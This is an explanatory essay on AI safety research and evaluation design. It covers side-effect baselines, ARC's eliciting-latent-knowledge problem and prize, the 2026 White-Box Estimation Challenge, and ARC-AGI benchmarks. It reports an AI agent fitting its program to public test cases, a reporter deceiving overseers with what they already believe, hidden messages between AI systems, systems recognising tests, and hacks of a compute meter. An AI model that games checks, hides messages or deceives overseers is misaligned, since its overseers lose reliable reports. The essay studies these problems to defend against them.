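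The designer also has to choose a baseline, the state of the world from which to measure change. With the obvious baseline, the world as it was when someone switched the agent on, the agent is also penalized for changes it didn't cause. A robot with this baseline can therefore reduce its penalty by taking food away from people in a restaurant before they eat it. Researchers call this interference, and *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna and colleagues, 2018) found that agents with this baseline do it.

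A second choice is the world as it would be if the agent had never acted. The diners would have eaten anyway, so the robot leaves them alone. Suppose, though, that a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the robot earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the robot, so once the robot has its reward, it can reduce its penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which is known as offsetting. *Low impact agency* (2023) points out that an agent with this baseline should undo its own actions as far as possible, even if undoing them causes harm.

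Krakovna and colleagues proposed a third baseline, the stepwise baseline, which is the world as it would be if the agent did nothing at this one step. After the rescue, doing nothing leaves the vase safe, so the robot has no reason to put it back. But sometimes an agent should undo what it has done. If it opens a door to get to the vase, and wind through the doorway would later blow something over, it should close the door. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) objects that the stepwise baseline removes the incentive for useful undoing as well as harmful undoing. It suggests going back to the second baseline and improving the task reward. If the robot earns a point for every moment the vase is intact, instead of a single reward for the rescue, it has a reason to keep the vase safe.

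| Baseline | A bad way to reduce the penalty |
|---|---|
| The world at the start | stop other people from changing things |
| The world if the agent had never acted | undo the task after collecting the reward |
| The world if the agent did nothing at this step | do nothing, even when that is dangerous |

In the last row, doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, which *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) gives as a reason for choosing this baseline. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) argues that inaction isn't always safe. If the software driving a car on a motorway does nothing, the car crashes, yet the stepwise penalty is still zero.

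All three baselines depend on the task reward to get the agent to do anything. Nayebi ranks a low-impact measure above the task, which avoids having to choose how heavily to penalize each unit of change. But then no task reward can outweigh a measurable impact, so this ranking could rule out a lot of ordinary work.

### The vault, the predictor and the reporter

An AI system can also pass a safety test by telling people what they already believe. In 2021, ARC posed a problem about this called "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK). *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes the problem's main example for newcomers. A diamond sits in a vault, and an AI system operates a complicated set of controls to keep robbers out. People watch the vault through a camera, but a robber might steal the diamond and put a screen in front of the camera showing a picture of the diamond.

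The problem involves two trained systems. The predictor forecasts what the camera will show, and may have to work out what is really happening in the vault to do this well. The reporter reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" According to ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, the goal is to get honest answers to "straightforward" questions, meaning those whose right answer is unambiguous and known to the model.

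Developers would train the reporter on cases that people have labelled. ARC worries that two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. The direct translator answers from the information inside the predictor. The human simulator answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happened | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator | Human label |
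|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | diamond | yes | yes | yes |
| Robber took it | empty pedestal | no | no | no |
| Robber took it and fooled the camera | diamond | no | yes | yes, or none |

The first two rows don't distinguish the reporters. Adding the third row to the training data rewards the human simulator, because people watching the video would label it "yes". A problem statement can easily require the reporter to be right when people are wrong, but nobody can score this requirement directly in the cases that matter.

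ELK also requires the predictor to stay competitive with one trained in the ordinary way. Otherwise a solver could train everything in simulated vaults, where the programmers know the truth. ARC turned down such proposals because realistic enough simulations would be very hard to build, and a predictor trained only in poor ones would perform worse than one trained on the real world.

### Proposals and counterexamples

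ARC works on ELK by having one side propose a training method and the other look for a counterexample, a possible situation in which the method produces a dishonest reporter. The counterexample doesn't have to be likely. If the second side finds one, the first repairs the method or tries another. In early 2022, ARC could describe a counterexample to every method it had thought of, and acknowledged that these situations might never come up in practice.

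This worst-case standard excludes methods that work only by luck. For example, training often favours simple and fast solutions, so a developer might hope that it will produce the direct translator. That works if direct translation is simpler than simulating a person. But the other side can assume that the predictor represents the world so differently from people that translating it takes far more computation than guessing what a person would believe. The proposal then fails unless there is some other reason why training would produce the direct translator.

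For example, several people suggested rewarding reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. When a genuine video and a faked one look identical, the human simulator gives the same answers for both, while the direct translator's answers differ. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's internal state as a source of random numbers to choose a story that fits the video. It sometimes says "the diamond is safe" and sometimes "someone fooled the camera", each as often as a person would consider likely, so its answers vary as required without depending on what really happened.

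### The 2022 prize

ARC opened the problem to the public in January 2022, offering $5,000 to $50,000 for a proposed method. A proposal could win if it handled all the counterexamples ARC had listed, even if ARC then found a new one that broke it. ARC's *ELK First Round Contest Winners* reports that an early round covered 30 proposals from 25 people and awarded $70,000 to eight of them. Holden Karnofsky would have received another $15,000, but was ineligible as a member of ARC's board.

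The Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received 197 proposals when the contest ended in February. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000, a total of $274,000. None of the winners had solved the problem, so the contest paid them for making the remaining counterexamples more far-fetched. ARC gave a prize if breaking the proposal required a substantial new pessimistic assumption about the world, and usually an honorable mention if a simpler counterexample was enough.

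ARC sorted about 90% of the proposals into families, each with its counterexamples:

| Proposed method | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that depend on what is really happening | The reporter picks a plausible story at random |
| Penalize reporters that would help predict what people believe | A scrambled human simulator, which nobody can adapt to that purpose |
| Reward answers that help another AI system | The reporter hides messages to that system in its answers |
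| Require similar answers when the predictor's state is similar | A tiny change in the state, like adding "not" to a sentence, can mean a big change in the world |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | Working out what a person will believe sometimes takes less information than working out the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state first | The best compression may keep only what a person would believe |
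| Change one answer inside the predictor and check that the others change sensibly | The reporter detects the change and simulates a person's beliefs about it |
| Train reporters for a series of slowly improving predictors | A predictor acquires a new way of predicting, and adding a human simulator for it is the easiest update |
| Let the predictor hand over part of its work to a model of human reasoning | The predictor describes an imaginary world in which that model does useful calculations |

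In the third family, the reporter can hide a message in its choice of words, so contestants restricted the possible answers and required them to be consistent with one another. ARC replied that the reporter could still hide information in its answers about things nobody can see, such as events on the far side of the moon. Banning questions unrelated to the vault would not solve this, because people also can't see whether someone has tampered with the camera, and they need to ask about that.

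A proposal to reward answers that are useful to people failed because the human simulator's answers, which fit people's own picture of the world, help them predict the video at least as well as the truth would.

ARC admitted that it had made many fuzzy judgment calls and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest. In the comments, one contestant argued that no known counterexample applied to an entry that had received an honorable mention. The ARC researcher who replied had misremembered the entry, reconstructed it from the contestant's document, and asked for pseudocode. A counterexample can only refute a precise method, and many entries were probably not precise enough for either side to be sure whether one applied.

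### Whether the worst case is too strict

A method that fails ARC's standard might still work on every AI system anyone builds. ARC expects that, in practice, the best way to compress a predictor's state would include some direct translation. A developer who needs a reporter next year may reasonably choose a method that usually works, since nobody has found one that meets the standard.

Another commenter on the contest results made the stronger objection that the worst-case standard rules out the most promising approaches. Training data never fully determines what a model learns, so a solution has to rely on some assumption about the model's structure. If the solution must work for every possible model, it can't make such an assumption, so a solution may not exist.

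Mark Xu, then at ARC, had said in the same discussion that after about nine months of work, ARC had mostly ruled out a simple trick but hadn't found a fundamental obstacle. He put the chance that a full worst-case solution was possible at perhaps one in three. ARC planned to relax the problem only after finding a counterexample that seemed to show why the original was impossible, or after a long time without tangible progress. This doesn't directly answer the objection, but it is a reason to delay relaxing the standard, because if ARC relaxed it after every failure, it would never learn whether the strict version was impossible or only difficult.

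Xu hoped that within a year ARC would make significant progress towards a solution or towards understanding why the problem is hard. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a method that meets the original standard. ARC's problems from 2024 to 2026, including the backdoor-defence game and the matching sampling principle, don't involve training a reporter. One hope behind them is that someone who can explain why the camera normally shows a diamond could notice when it shows one for a different reason, without asking the AI system anything.

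## A contest with metered computation

ARC judged the ELK proposals by reading them, but software did most of the judging in its 2026 contest, the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge. Entrants had to submit a program that estimates the average outputs of a neural network from its weights. "White-box" means that the program has access to the weights, whereas a black-box method only supplies inputs and reads outputs. AIcrowd, a platform that hosts AI contests, counted the arithmetic each program performed and ranked the programs by accuracy and computation. The prizes totaled more than $150,000.

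The Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* explains that ARC eventually wants to find out whether an advanced AI system would undermine human control in some unusual situation. Running the system on many inputs may not reveal this, because an intelligent system may recognize a test. ARC therefore wants methods that work from the weights, and it is starting with networks whose weights are random. Hilton (2026), in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, compares this to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step would be to follow the network through training, which is much harder. The methods of Wu and colleagues broke down as the number of layers grew, and ARC hoped that contestants would improve them.

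### The task and the score

Each network had the same number of neurons in every layer. Each layer multiplied its input by a matrix of random weights and replaced negative results with zero. The network's input was a list of independent random numbers from the standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1). The program received the weights and had to estimate the average value of each neuron in the last layer.

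After a warm-up round, Phase 1 ran from 18 June to the end of July, with networks 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The budget for each network was 2.72 × 10¹¹ FLOPs (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). Running such a network once takes about 2 × 256² × 32, or 4.2 million, FLOPs, so the budget allowed about 65,000 runs.

No formula gives the exact averages, so AIcrowd estimated them by sampling. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), these reference targets took about 15,000 times as much computation as an entry could use, or about a billion runs. *A technique census of Phase 1* reports that two participants inferred the same number from the targets. A simple formula does give the exact averages for the first layer, so they could use the errors in the published first-layer targets to work out how many samples AIcrowd had drawn.

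AIcrowd's *Problem Setup* defines the score for one network as

squared error × max(0.1, computation used / budget).

The final score was the average over many networks, and lower was better. If a program exceeded the budget on a network, the grader replaced the program's estimates with zeros and gave no discount.

For plain sampling, the number of runs doesn't affect the score as long as the program uses at least 10% of the budget, because halving the runs doubles the squared error and halves the computation counted. The 10% minimum stops inaccurate programs from winning by computing very little. Without it, a program that computed nothing and returned zeros would get a perfect score of zero, instead of about 0.08, which is more than 100,000 times worse than sampling.

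| Trivial solution | Rule against it | What the rule still allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on millions of inputs | a budget worth about 65,000 runs | 65,000 well-chosen inputs |
| Store the answers | a final ranking on new random networks | stored inputs and fitted constants |
| Return zeros at no cost | a minimum charge of 10% of the budget | the same zeros, with a terrible score |
| Use faster hardware | a budget in FLOPs, not seconds | algorithms that need fewer FLOPs |
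| Exploit the word "mechanistic" | no such condition for the main prizes | any kind of sampling |

A Phase 1 network has 2.1 million random weights, so no table could cover the possible networks. The weights correspond to the random context in the matching sampling principle. But the rules let entrants do unlimited work beforehand. At a public meeting in July, summarized in AIcrowd's *Townhall Summary & Recording* (2026), the organisers confirmed that entrants could train their programs offline on other random networks, and that nobody could track how much computation this took.

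The participant keenanpepper tried this on a large scale, training an estimator on about 499,000 networks. It scored three times worse than plain sampling. The participant then found that the component the estimator was designed around used 61% of the computation and had almost no effect on the answers.

### How the meter worked

Entrants wrote their programs with flopscope, a library that imitates the standard Python library for numerical work and counts every operation. In Phase 1 they could also compute outside flopscope, but AIcrowd counted each second of that work as 10¹¹ FLOPs, more than a third of the budget.

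The charge for time spent outside the meter could matter more than the counted arithmetic. *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) describes a rewritten program that gave practically the same answers with 524 million fewer counted operations. But the program spent about 2.2 seconds longer outside the meter, which added 222 billion FLOPs to the charge, so skye_nygaard rejected the rewrite.

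### Input points prepared in advance

Plain sampling had a squared error of 6.47 × 10⁻⁷ in Phase 1. The best published entries ran the network in much the same way but chose the inputs more carefully, and several used a fixed set called the Kerdock points.

The method depends on the fact that doubling the input to these networks doubles the value of every neuron, so the length of the input only scales the output. For a normally distributed input, length and direction are also independent. The average output is therefore the average input length (about 16 for 256 numbers) times the average output over all inputs of length 1. Only the second average is hard to find. To estimate it, an entrant can look for a finite set of directions that represents all of them well, instead of drawing directions at random.

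In two dimensions, the directions form a circle of radius 1. The average of x⁴ over this circle is 3/8. Averaging over only the four points where the axes cross the circle gives 1/2. Adding the four points on the diagonals gives exactly 3/8. These eight points give the right average for every polynomial up to degree 7.

The Kerdock construction does something similar in 256 dimensions. It supplies 129 sets of 256 perpendicular axes, with any two axes from different sets meeting at the same angle, about 86.4 degrees. Each axis has two ends, which makes 129 × 256 × 2 = 66,048 points. These points give the right average for every polynomial up to degree 5. A network's output isn't a polynomial, so the result is an approximation, but skye_nygaard's entry had a squared error 2.7 times lower than plain sampling.

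Running the network on all these points took almost 99% of the budget. skye_nygaard cut this to 64% with the Strassen–Winograd method, which multiplies two matrices by splitting each into four blocks and using seven block multiplications instead of eight. With five levels of splitting, the method needs 16,807 small multiplications instead of 32,768. The answers stayed practically the same. The lower error and the reduction in metered computation made the score 4.2 times better than plain sampling's, but the reduction in computation did not come from understanding networks.

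skye_nygaard chose the points once, without looking at the weights of any network to be graded, and used them for every network. The contest drew new weights each time but kept the same distribution of inputs, so entrants could work out in advance which inputs to try. Hellman's tables exploit a fixed cipher in the same way. Drawing a different normal distribution for each network would not have prevented this, because stretching and rotating the prepared points adapts them to the new distribution. Preparation would be much harder if entrants could only request inputs from an unknown source. Wu and colleagues list estimation with inputs of that kind as a key challenge for future work.

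*A Technique Census of Phase 1* (jamesrahenry, 2026), an update to the earlier census, reports proofs by two participants that the Kerdock points leave little room for improvement. kaileh57 showed that no fixed set of up to 66,048 points, even with unequal positive weights, could lower the expected error by more than about 0.02%. ely2sh showed that, among sets built from several groups of perpendicular axes, the equal angles minimize the error. Both proofs concern idealized, infinitely wide networks, but they suggest that a much lower error from the same number of runs requires using the particular network's own weights.

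### Sampling against mechanistic estimates in Phase 1

The table gives results from the public leaderboard, in units of 10⁻⁷.

| Phase 1 entry | Squared error | Share of budget charged | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 6.47 | 100% | 6.47 |
| Kerdock points (skye_nygaard) | 2.42 | 64% | 1.55 |
| Kerdock points with a mechanistic correction (Team Puffi) | 1.89 | 48% | 0.91 |
| Mechanistic, best published score | 58.9 | 17% | 9.97 |
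| Mechanistic, lower error but higher charge (Team Puffi) | 26.6 | 62% | 16.5 |
| Top of the final public leaderboard, method unpublished | 0.36 | 51% | 0.18 |

The fourth row comes from *Stabilizing cumulant propagation at depth 32*, which scored about 1.5 times worse than plain sampling and about 11 times worse than Team Puffi's best. *Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a similar result. Its team began with a mechanistic estimator and ended with an improved sampler that scored 23 times better.

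Most mechanistic entries used some form of cumulant propagation, the approach of Wu and colleagues. Such a program calculates the average of each neuron in the first layer and how the neurons vary together, then the same statistics for the next layer, and so on, without running the network on any inputs. More elaborate versions also track third cumulants, which measure how lopsided the distribution is. Each layer introduces a small error because these statistics don't describe the distribution completely, and the errors accumulate over 32 layers.

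These methods need very little computation when low accuracy is enough. AIcrowd's documentation estimates that, for an 8-layer network, the simplest version reaches about 1% accuracy with 10,000 times less computation than sampling. However, sampling becomes steadily more accurate with more computation, while a formula that leaves something out does not.

jamesrahenry measured where the advantage changes sides, comparing a basic mechanistic estimator with plain sampling at equal computation on networks of different shapes. With 256 neurons and 32 layers, the two were about even. Wider networks favoured the mechanistic estimator and deeper ones favoured sampling. But equal computation at this width meant only about 512 runs, and the score gives no discount below 10% of the budget, which pays for about 6,500. The contest therefore let sampling use about 13 times as many runs for the same charge.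 The minimum charge, introduced to exclude worthless programs, also put very cheap mechanistic programs at a disadvantage.

Mechanistic estimates were more useful as a correction to sampling. Team Puffi calculated the averages in the ninth layer mechanistically and compared them with the averages from its Kerdock points. It then predicted how the difference would affect the last layer and subtracted most of the predicted effect. In a test on 50 networks, this lowered the squared error by 17.6%.

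The original write-ups support the census on the main numbers, including skye_nygaard's score and its ratio to plain sampling, but some details are less certain. The census advises entrants never to use only some of the Kerdock points, but skye_nygaard describes the experiment behind this advice as an archived projection with low-precision weights, not an official measurement. The census also said that one entrant had fallen from 16th to 40th place while improving. It added a correction after the entrant pointed out that AIcrowd had changed the grading software in between. One team measured a gain of about 19% from the last of the 129 sets of axes, while another measured less than 1%.

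The published methods are also an unusual sample of the submissions. One participant scanned 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the participant's own, nearly all without a write-up. Entrants competing for the score prizes had a reason to keep their methods secret. The final leader's error was about a fifth of that of Team Puffi's best entry. jamesrahenry suspects that the leader found a way to weight the Kerdock points differently for each network, because other entrants had shown that ideal weights, chosen using the right answers, would give a gain of about that size. If so, this would be a real discovery about how to use a network's weights, but nobody outside the winning team seems to know.

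### Faults in the measurement

ARC warned from the start that the FLOP counter was "definitely hackable". A program could, for example, change the count stored in the computer's memory. AIcrowd prohibited this and could disqualify offenders, so the rule depended on people noticing violations.

Other errors came from the meter. The participant mliston found that flopscope counted the multiplications but not the additions in one unusual matrix operation, which nearly doubled the number of runs an entry could make within its compute limit. An entry using the bug reached a score of 8.62 × 10⁻⁸, good enough for 11th place in the census. mliston reported the bug, declared the entry invalid and put forward another, which scored 1.33 × 10⁻⁷. A different participant had checked the standard operations and found none that were undercounted, but that audit didn't cover operations as unusual as this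 one.

For part of Phase 1, two entries led the leaderboard with scores of 9.5 × 10⁻¹¹ and 1.5 × 10⁻⁹. Their squared errors were a few parts in a billion. Plain sampling would need hundreds of times the budget to get that close, and the census estimated that such errors were within a small factor of the noise in the reference targets. No published method could explain them. Both entries disappeared when AIcrowd rescored the leaderboard in August, while nearly all the other scores stayed the same. jamesrahenry describes them as "removed, not explained", so it isn't clear whether the entrants had exploited the meter, obtained the targets, or done something else.

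An AI agent also fitted its program to the public test cases. The participant violeta was using GPT 5.5 to improve an estimator, and a second AI model found the problem when it audited the code. violeta then banned agents from generating their own test cases for evaluation. Such a program can do well on the public leaderboard, but the fitting would not help it in the final ranking, because AIcrowd planned to run each team's chosen entry on networks that nobody had seen.

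Public scores may be misleading even for honest programs. keenanpepper found that the 50 networks behind the public leaderboard were probably not a typical selection, because only 0.19% of 20,000 random selections from the larger public collection were as easy. ely2sh rotated one set of input points in ten ways and found that the squared error on a single network varied by a factor of about three to five, so small differences between entries could easily be luck.

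### Phase 2: wider networks and no unmetered work

AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) sets out the changes for Phase 2, which closed on 17 October 2026. Programs now had to do all their computation through flopscope, except for up to 0.4 seconds per network of bookkeeping, such as loops and choosing the next operation. They could not use other numerical libraries, compiled code or parallel processes, or interfere with the meter. Automated checks examined every submission, and people reviewed any that remained unclear.

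Entrants could still include data files, such as lookup tables and other precomputed results. The organisers reserved the right to disqualify an entry if they decided that a file was "not genuinely data". No simple test separates data from computation. A table of products is data, but a program that looks products up avoids multiplications that the meter would have counted. AIcrowd therefore used both a strict time limit on uncounted work and the organisers' judgement of the files.

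The networks also became wider and shallower. AIcrowd explained that the best Phase 1 methods had tended to be variations of sampling, and that the new shape would make cumulant propagation more competitive.

| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per layer | 256 | 1,024 |
| Layers | 32 | 16 |
| Budget in FLOPs | 2.72 × 10¹¹ | 2.20 × 10¹² |
| Runs the budget pays for | about 65,000 | about 65,500 |
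| Score of plain sampling | 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ | about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Score of a leading published mechanistic entry | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁹ |

The Phase 2 score in the last row comes from *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo. This mechanistic entry scored more than 200 times better than plain sampling and ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard on 10 September. Even the simple covariance-propagation example that ARC supplied beat sampling by a factor of three. It used 2.35% of the budget but was scored as if it had used 10%, the minimum, which made its score about four times worse.

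The new shape also made the Kerdock points much less practical. In 1,024 dimensions, the full construction has 513 sets of axes and about 1.05 million points, so using all of them would take 16 times as many runs as the budget allowed.

Wu and colleagues' own method would have used 3.7 times the computation budget on these networks, so 504aldo first had to reduce the computation it needed. The third cumulants of 1,024 neurons form a table of about a billion numbers. 504aldo stored each layer's contribution in compressed form and found that calculating the next layer required only two small parts of the full table. Contributions from much earlier layers could also share a smaller set of directions, which reduced the computation further. ARC had suggested something similar in July, noting that activity in deep layers varies mainly along a few directions.

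The largest remaining gain in accuracy came from a pattern in the fourth cumulants. Following these in full took too much computation, but 504aldo noticed that one important part of them was roughly proportional to the covariances, which measure how pairs of neurons vary together. Replacing that part with the covariances, multiplied by one number per layer, cut the squared error from 4.2 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.2 × 10⁻⁸. 504aldo calls the reason for the pattern an open question. Another participant found that it faded in later layers, but the two had measured different quantities, and 504aldo corrected the description. The method is mechanistic in the sense that it never runs the network on sample inputs, but part of its accuracy depends on an observed pattern and some fitted constants.

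After that, 504aldo's accuracy hardly changed, but the score nearly halved because computation fell from 51% of the budget to 25%, partly through Strassen–Winograd multiplication. The organisers confirmed on 11 September that entrants could use this method without limit.

Anthropic's model Claude wrote all the code under 504aldo's direction, and 504aldo published it while the contest was still running. A commenter then counted 13 identical submissions under other people's accounts. Another participant, working from the same code, changed one number that controlled the matrix multiplication, improved the score by about 3.5%, and rose 14 places. Random networks and a FLOP budget don't prevent the trivial solution of copying a published program. 504aldo didn't mind the copies, and they helped others find improvements, but they made a high rank weaker evidence that an entrant understood the problem.

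The new shape favoured the kind of solution ARC wanted, but the change was reasonable because Wu and colleagues had already shown that width helps their method, and AIcrowd announced its reason before anyone submitted. The change does limit what the results can show. Phase 2 provides good evidence that mechanistic estimates can beat sampling by a large margin on wide networks with 16 layers, but it doesn't settle the harder case from Phase 1. Wu and colleagues say it is unknown whether any mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or on narrow networks when the required error becomes very small.

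All these scores are provisional. According to a participant's question on the contest forum, AIcrowd was due to announce the winners on 15 November 2026, after running the chosen entries on new networks. As of early December, the final rankings may not be public. The leading Phase 2 entries in September were more accurate than 504aldo's and used about 15% of the budget, and 504aldo could not work out how. AIcrowd has promised a report on the methods entrants submitted.

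### A second prize awarded by judgement

A method could score well without improving the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) understanding of the problem, so the contest also had a prize for the best algorithmic contribution, worth $10,000 in Phase 1 and $20,000 in Phase 2. Under the *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (2026), ARC will award it, at its discretion, to the method that most improves that understanding. ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in heavy sampling, finely tuned constants, careful performance optimization, and indecipherable code written by AI models.

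ARC planned to start with the write-ups of the highest-scoring entries and look for the one in which new mechanistic ideas had improved the score most. This criterion excludes copied programs, which contain no new ideas, and attractive theories that don't improve the score. In July, the organisers said that ARC would read roughly the top ten entries, possibly more. That suits Phase 2 well, but in Phase 1 the published mechanistic entries scored worse than plain sampling. ARC would have had to read much further down the list to find them, or reward a mechanistic component in a sampler, such as Team Puffi's correction.

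Entrants also had to disclose how much of their code and explanations came from AI models, and to label any explanation they had not checked. ARC encouraged the use of AI models but wasn't sure it could learn general lessons from strong entries written mostly by AI. An entrant who can't explain their program may still win a score prize, but has little chance of winning this one.

The main weakness of the second prize is that it depends on the undefined word "mechanistic". skye_nygaard described replacing random inputs with the Kerdock points as the "first mechanistic step" and reducing the compute needed for the arithmetic as the second. ARC would probably disagree, since the Kerdock method still averages the network's outputs over a set of examples. An entrant can't prove ARC wrong, and with $20,000 at stake a disagreement could matter. But the score prizes, worth four times as much in each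 phase, didn't depend on the word.

ARC accepted every kind of method for those prizes because it ultimately wants whichever works best, and it expected mechanistic methods to win. This was a fair way to test that expectation. Banning sampling would have required defining it, and would have hidden how strong improved sampling was in Phase 1. But accepting every method also led many entrants to spend their time on sampling, which ARC considers less interesting. The contest also couldn't test ARC's main reason for preferring mechanistic methods, because a random network doesn't behave differently when tested and its average output doesn't depend on a rare catastrophe. Sampling could win on such networks and still be useless on a system that can tell when it is being tested.

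ARC had hoped to replace its judgement with a formal condition. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) describes a conjecture that some mechanistic estimator always does strictly better than sampling. The measure is roughly the sum of the squared errors at budgets of one run, two runs, three runs and so on. For sampling, the squared error after N runs is proportional to 1/N, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. The conjecture was that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the sum finite. ARC could then have asked AI systems to search for estimators with this property, without defining "mechanistic".

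The conjecture is very likely false in the form ARC cared about. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version, and the proof checker Lean confirmed it. Hilton and colleagues say that the counterexample reveals a fundamental obstacle rather than a gap in the wording, though it doesn't refute the matching sampling principle. Even if the conjecture were true, it would not have given ARC a rule for its second prize, because quasi-Monte Carlo methods often keep the sum finite too, and ARC doesn't count them as mechanistic.

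## Benchmarks built to resist shortcuts

ARC had to judge which contest entries were mechanistic because it had no definition that software could apply. Designers of AI benchmarks, which are sets of test items with a scoring rule, have the same difficulty defining words such as "reasoning". They can still keep the test items secret, remove items that a weak method solves, score effort as well as success, and run trivial solvers on the test before publishing it.

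ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks that François Chollet began in 2019, has used all of these methods. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, is unrelated to the Alignment Research Center.

### Program search on ARC-AGI-1

Each task in the first version, ARC-AGI-1, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to apply that rule to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so a solver can't store the answers in advance.

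A solver can search for the rule, though. It starts with a library of simple operations, such as rotating the grid or cropping it to one object, and tries every combination. If a combination gives the right output for all the example pairs, the solver runs it on the new grid. Like Levin's universal search, this needs a quick way to check candidates, which the example pairs provide.

The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams used a search of this kind and solved about 20% of the hidden tasks. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 49% of the hidden tasks were solved by at least one entry, and that most of the successful entries used variations of brute-force program search. The combined figure includes lucky guesses from all the entries, so it is only a rough measure of how much of the test search could solve.

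Search did well partly because the rules were short. According to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the benchmark, most ARC-AGI-1 tasks need only one or two reasoning steps. A library of 100 operations allows 10,000 two-step programs, which a computer testing a thousand a second can get through in ten seconds. The same library allows 10 billion five-step programs, which would take that computer about four months.

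Large amounts of computation also helped other methods. In late 2024 a preview of OpenAI's o3 model scored 76% at an estimated cost of $200 per task, and 88% at an estimated $20,000 per task.

### What ARC-AGI-2 removed

One stated goal of ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, was to be "less brute-forcible". Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that its designers removed every puzzle that brute force could solve. ARC Prize defines these puzzles in its release notes as the tasks that entrants had solved in the 2020 contest.

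The new tasks usually combine several rules or apply one rule repeatedly, which makes the programs that solve them longer. In one, the solver has to crop the grid to a framed area, resize the coloured objects, and fit each into a hole of the same shape. Reviewers looked for pairs of tasks that a single program would probably solve, and removed the overlap. At least two people from the general public had to solve each task, so the designers couldn't make the test harder by including impossible puzzles.

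Chollet and colleagues ran older systems on both versions:

| System | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Program search, winner in 2020 | 17.0% | 1.6% |
| o3-mini (high) | 34.5% | 3.0% |
| o3 (medium) | 53.0% | 3.0% |
| Neural network, winner in 2024 | 56.0% | 2.5% |

The new tasks were harder for every method, and the other systems lost an even larger share of their scores than the system in the first row. That row is therefore weak evidence that the designers had excluded search. Chollet and colleagues also treat scores below 5% as mostly noise.

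Later results suggest that the changes only made search more expensive. Case and Danger wrote a solver with no neural network that searches for short programs by repeatedly altering promising ones. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks at $0.000035 per task, while the winner of the 2025 contest solved 24% of the hidden tasks at $0.20 per task. This comparison probably overstates how well Case and Danger's solver does, since anyone can study the public tasks while designing a solver. Combined with the 2025 winner's system, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, but that doesn't show how it would do alone on hidden tasks.

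Search also works better when a language model suggests the candidates. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution, tests it on the examples, and uses the result to improve the next proposal. A loop built by the company Poetiq raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

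By the end of 2026, several teams had beaten ARC-AGI-2 on modest hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won that year's contest with 91.25% on the private tasks, and that four teams passed the 85% needed for the grand prize. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard. It had twelve hours on four graphics processors and no internet access. Several copies of a language model wrote and tested programs independently, and another step inspected and revised their answers.

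This is still program search, but the model has to think of a plausible rule before it can test one. ARC-AGI-2 may therefore be enough to exclude blind enumeration, but it doesn't exclude every method that generates and tests programs, and it is hard to see how any puzzle with checkable examples could.

### How a hidden test leaks

Keeping test items secret prevents solvers from storing the answers, but each published score reveals a little about those answers. If an entrant changes the answer to one task and the score rises from 20 to 21 out of 100, the new answer must be right. The organisers used the same 100 hidden tasks in four ARC-AGI-1 contests, and Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores on them.

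ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 tasks. Entrants see their scores on one set during the contest, and the other decides the final ranking. The Alignment Research Center's estimation contest also ranked entries on fresh instances, but its organisers could generate as many random networks as they liked, whereas people have to write and test every ARC-AGI puzzle.

Keeping the puzzles secret also does little to stop a developer from preparing a model for the whole type of puzzle. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the third version, describes how a developer could ask a model to invent and solve similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically, and train the model on the successful reasoning. After the model has trained on millions of puzzles, the hidden ones may closely resemble some it has already seen.

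ARC Prize (2025) found a sign that Gemini 3 Deep Think had been trained on ARC-AGI data. The prompt presented the grids as arrays of numbers and mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor colours, yet the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches the benchmark's colour code. ARC Prize couldn't tell whether developers had trained on such data deliberately, or how much the training had raised the scores.

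### Hidden games and counted actions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. Only 25 of the 135 games are public, and these are easier than the private ones and deliberately different from them.

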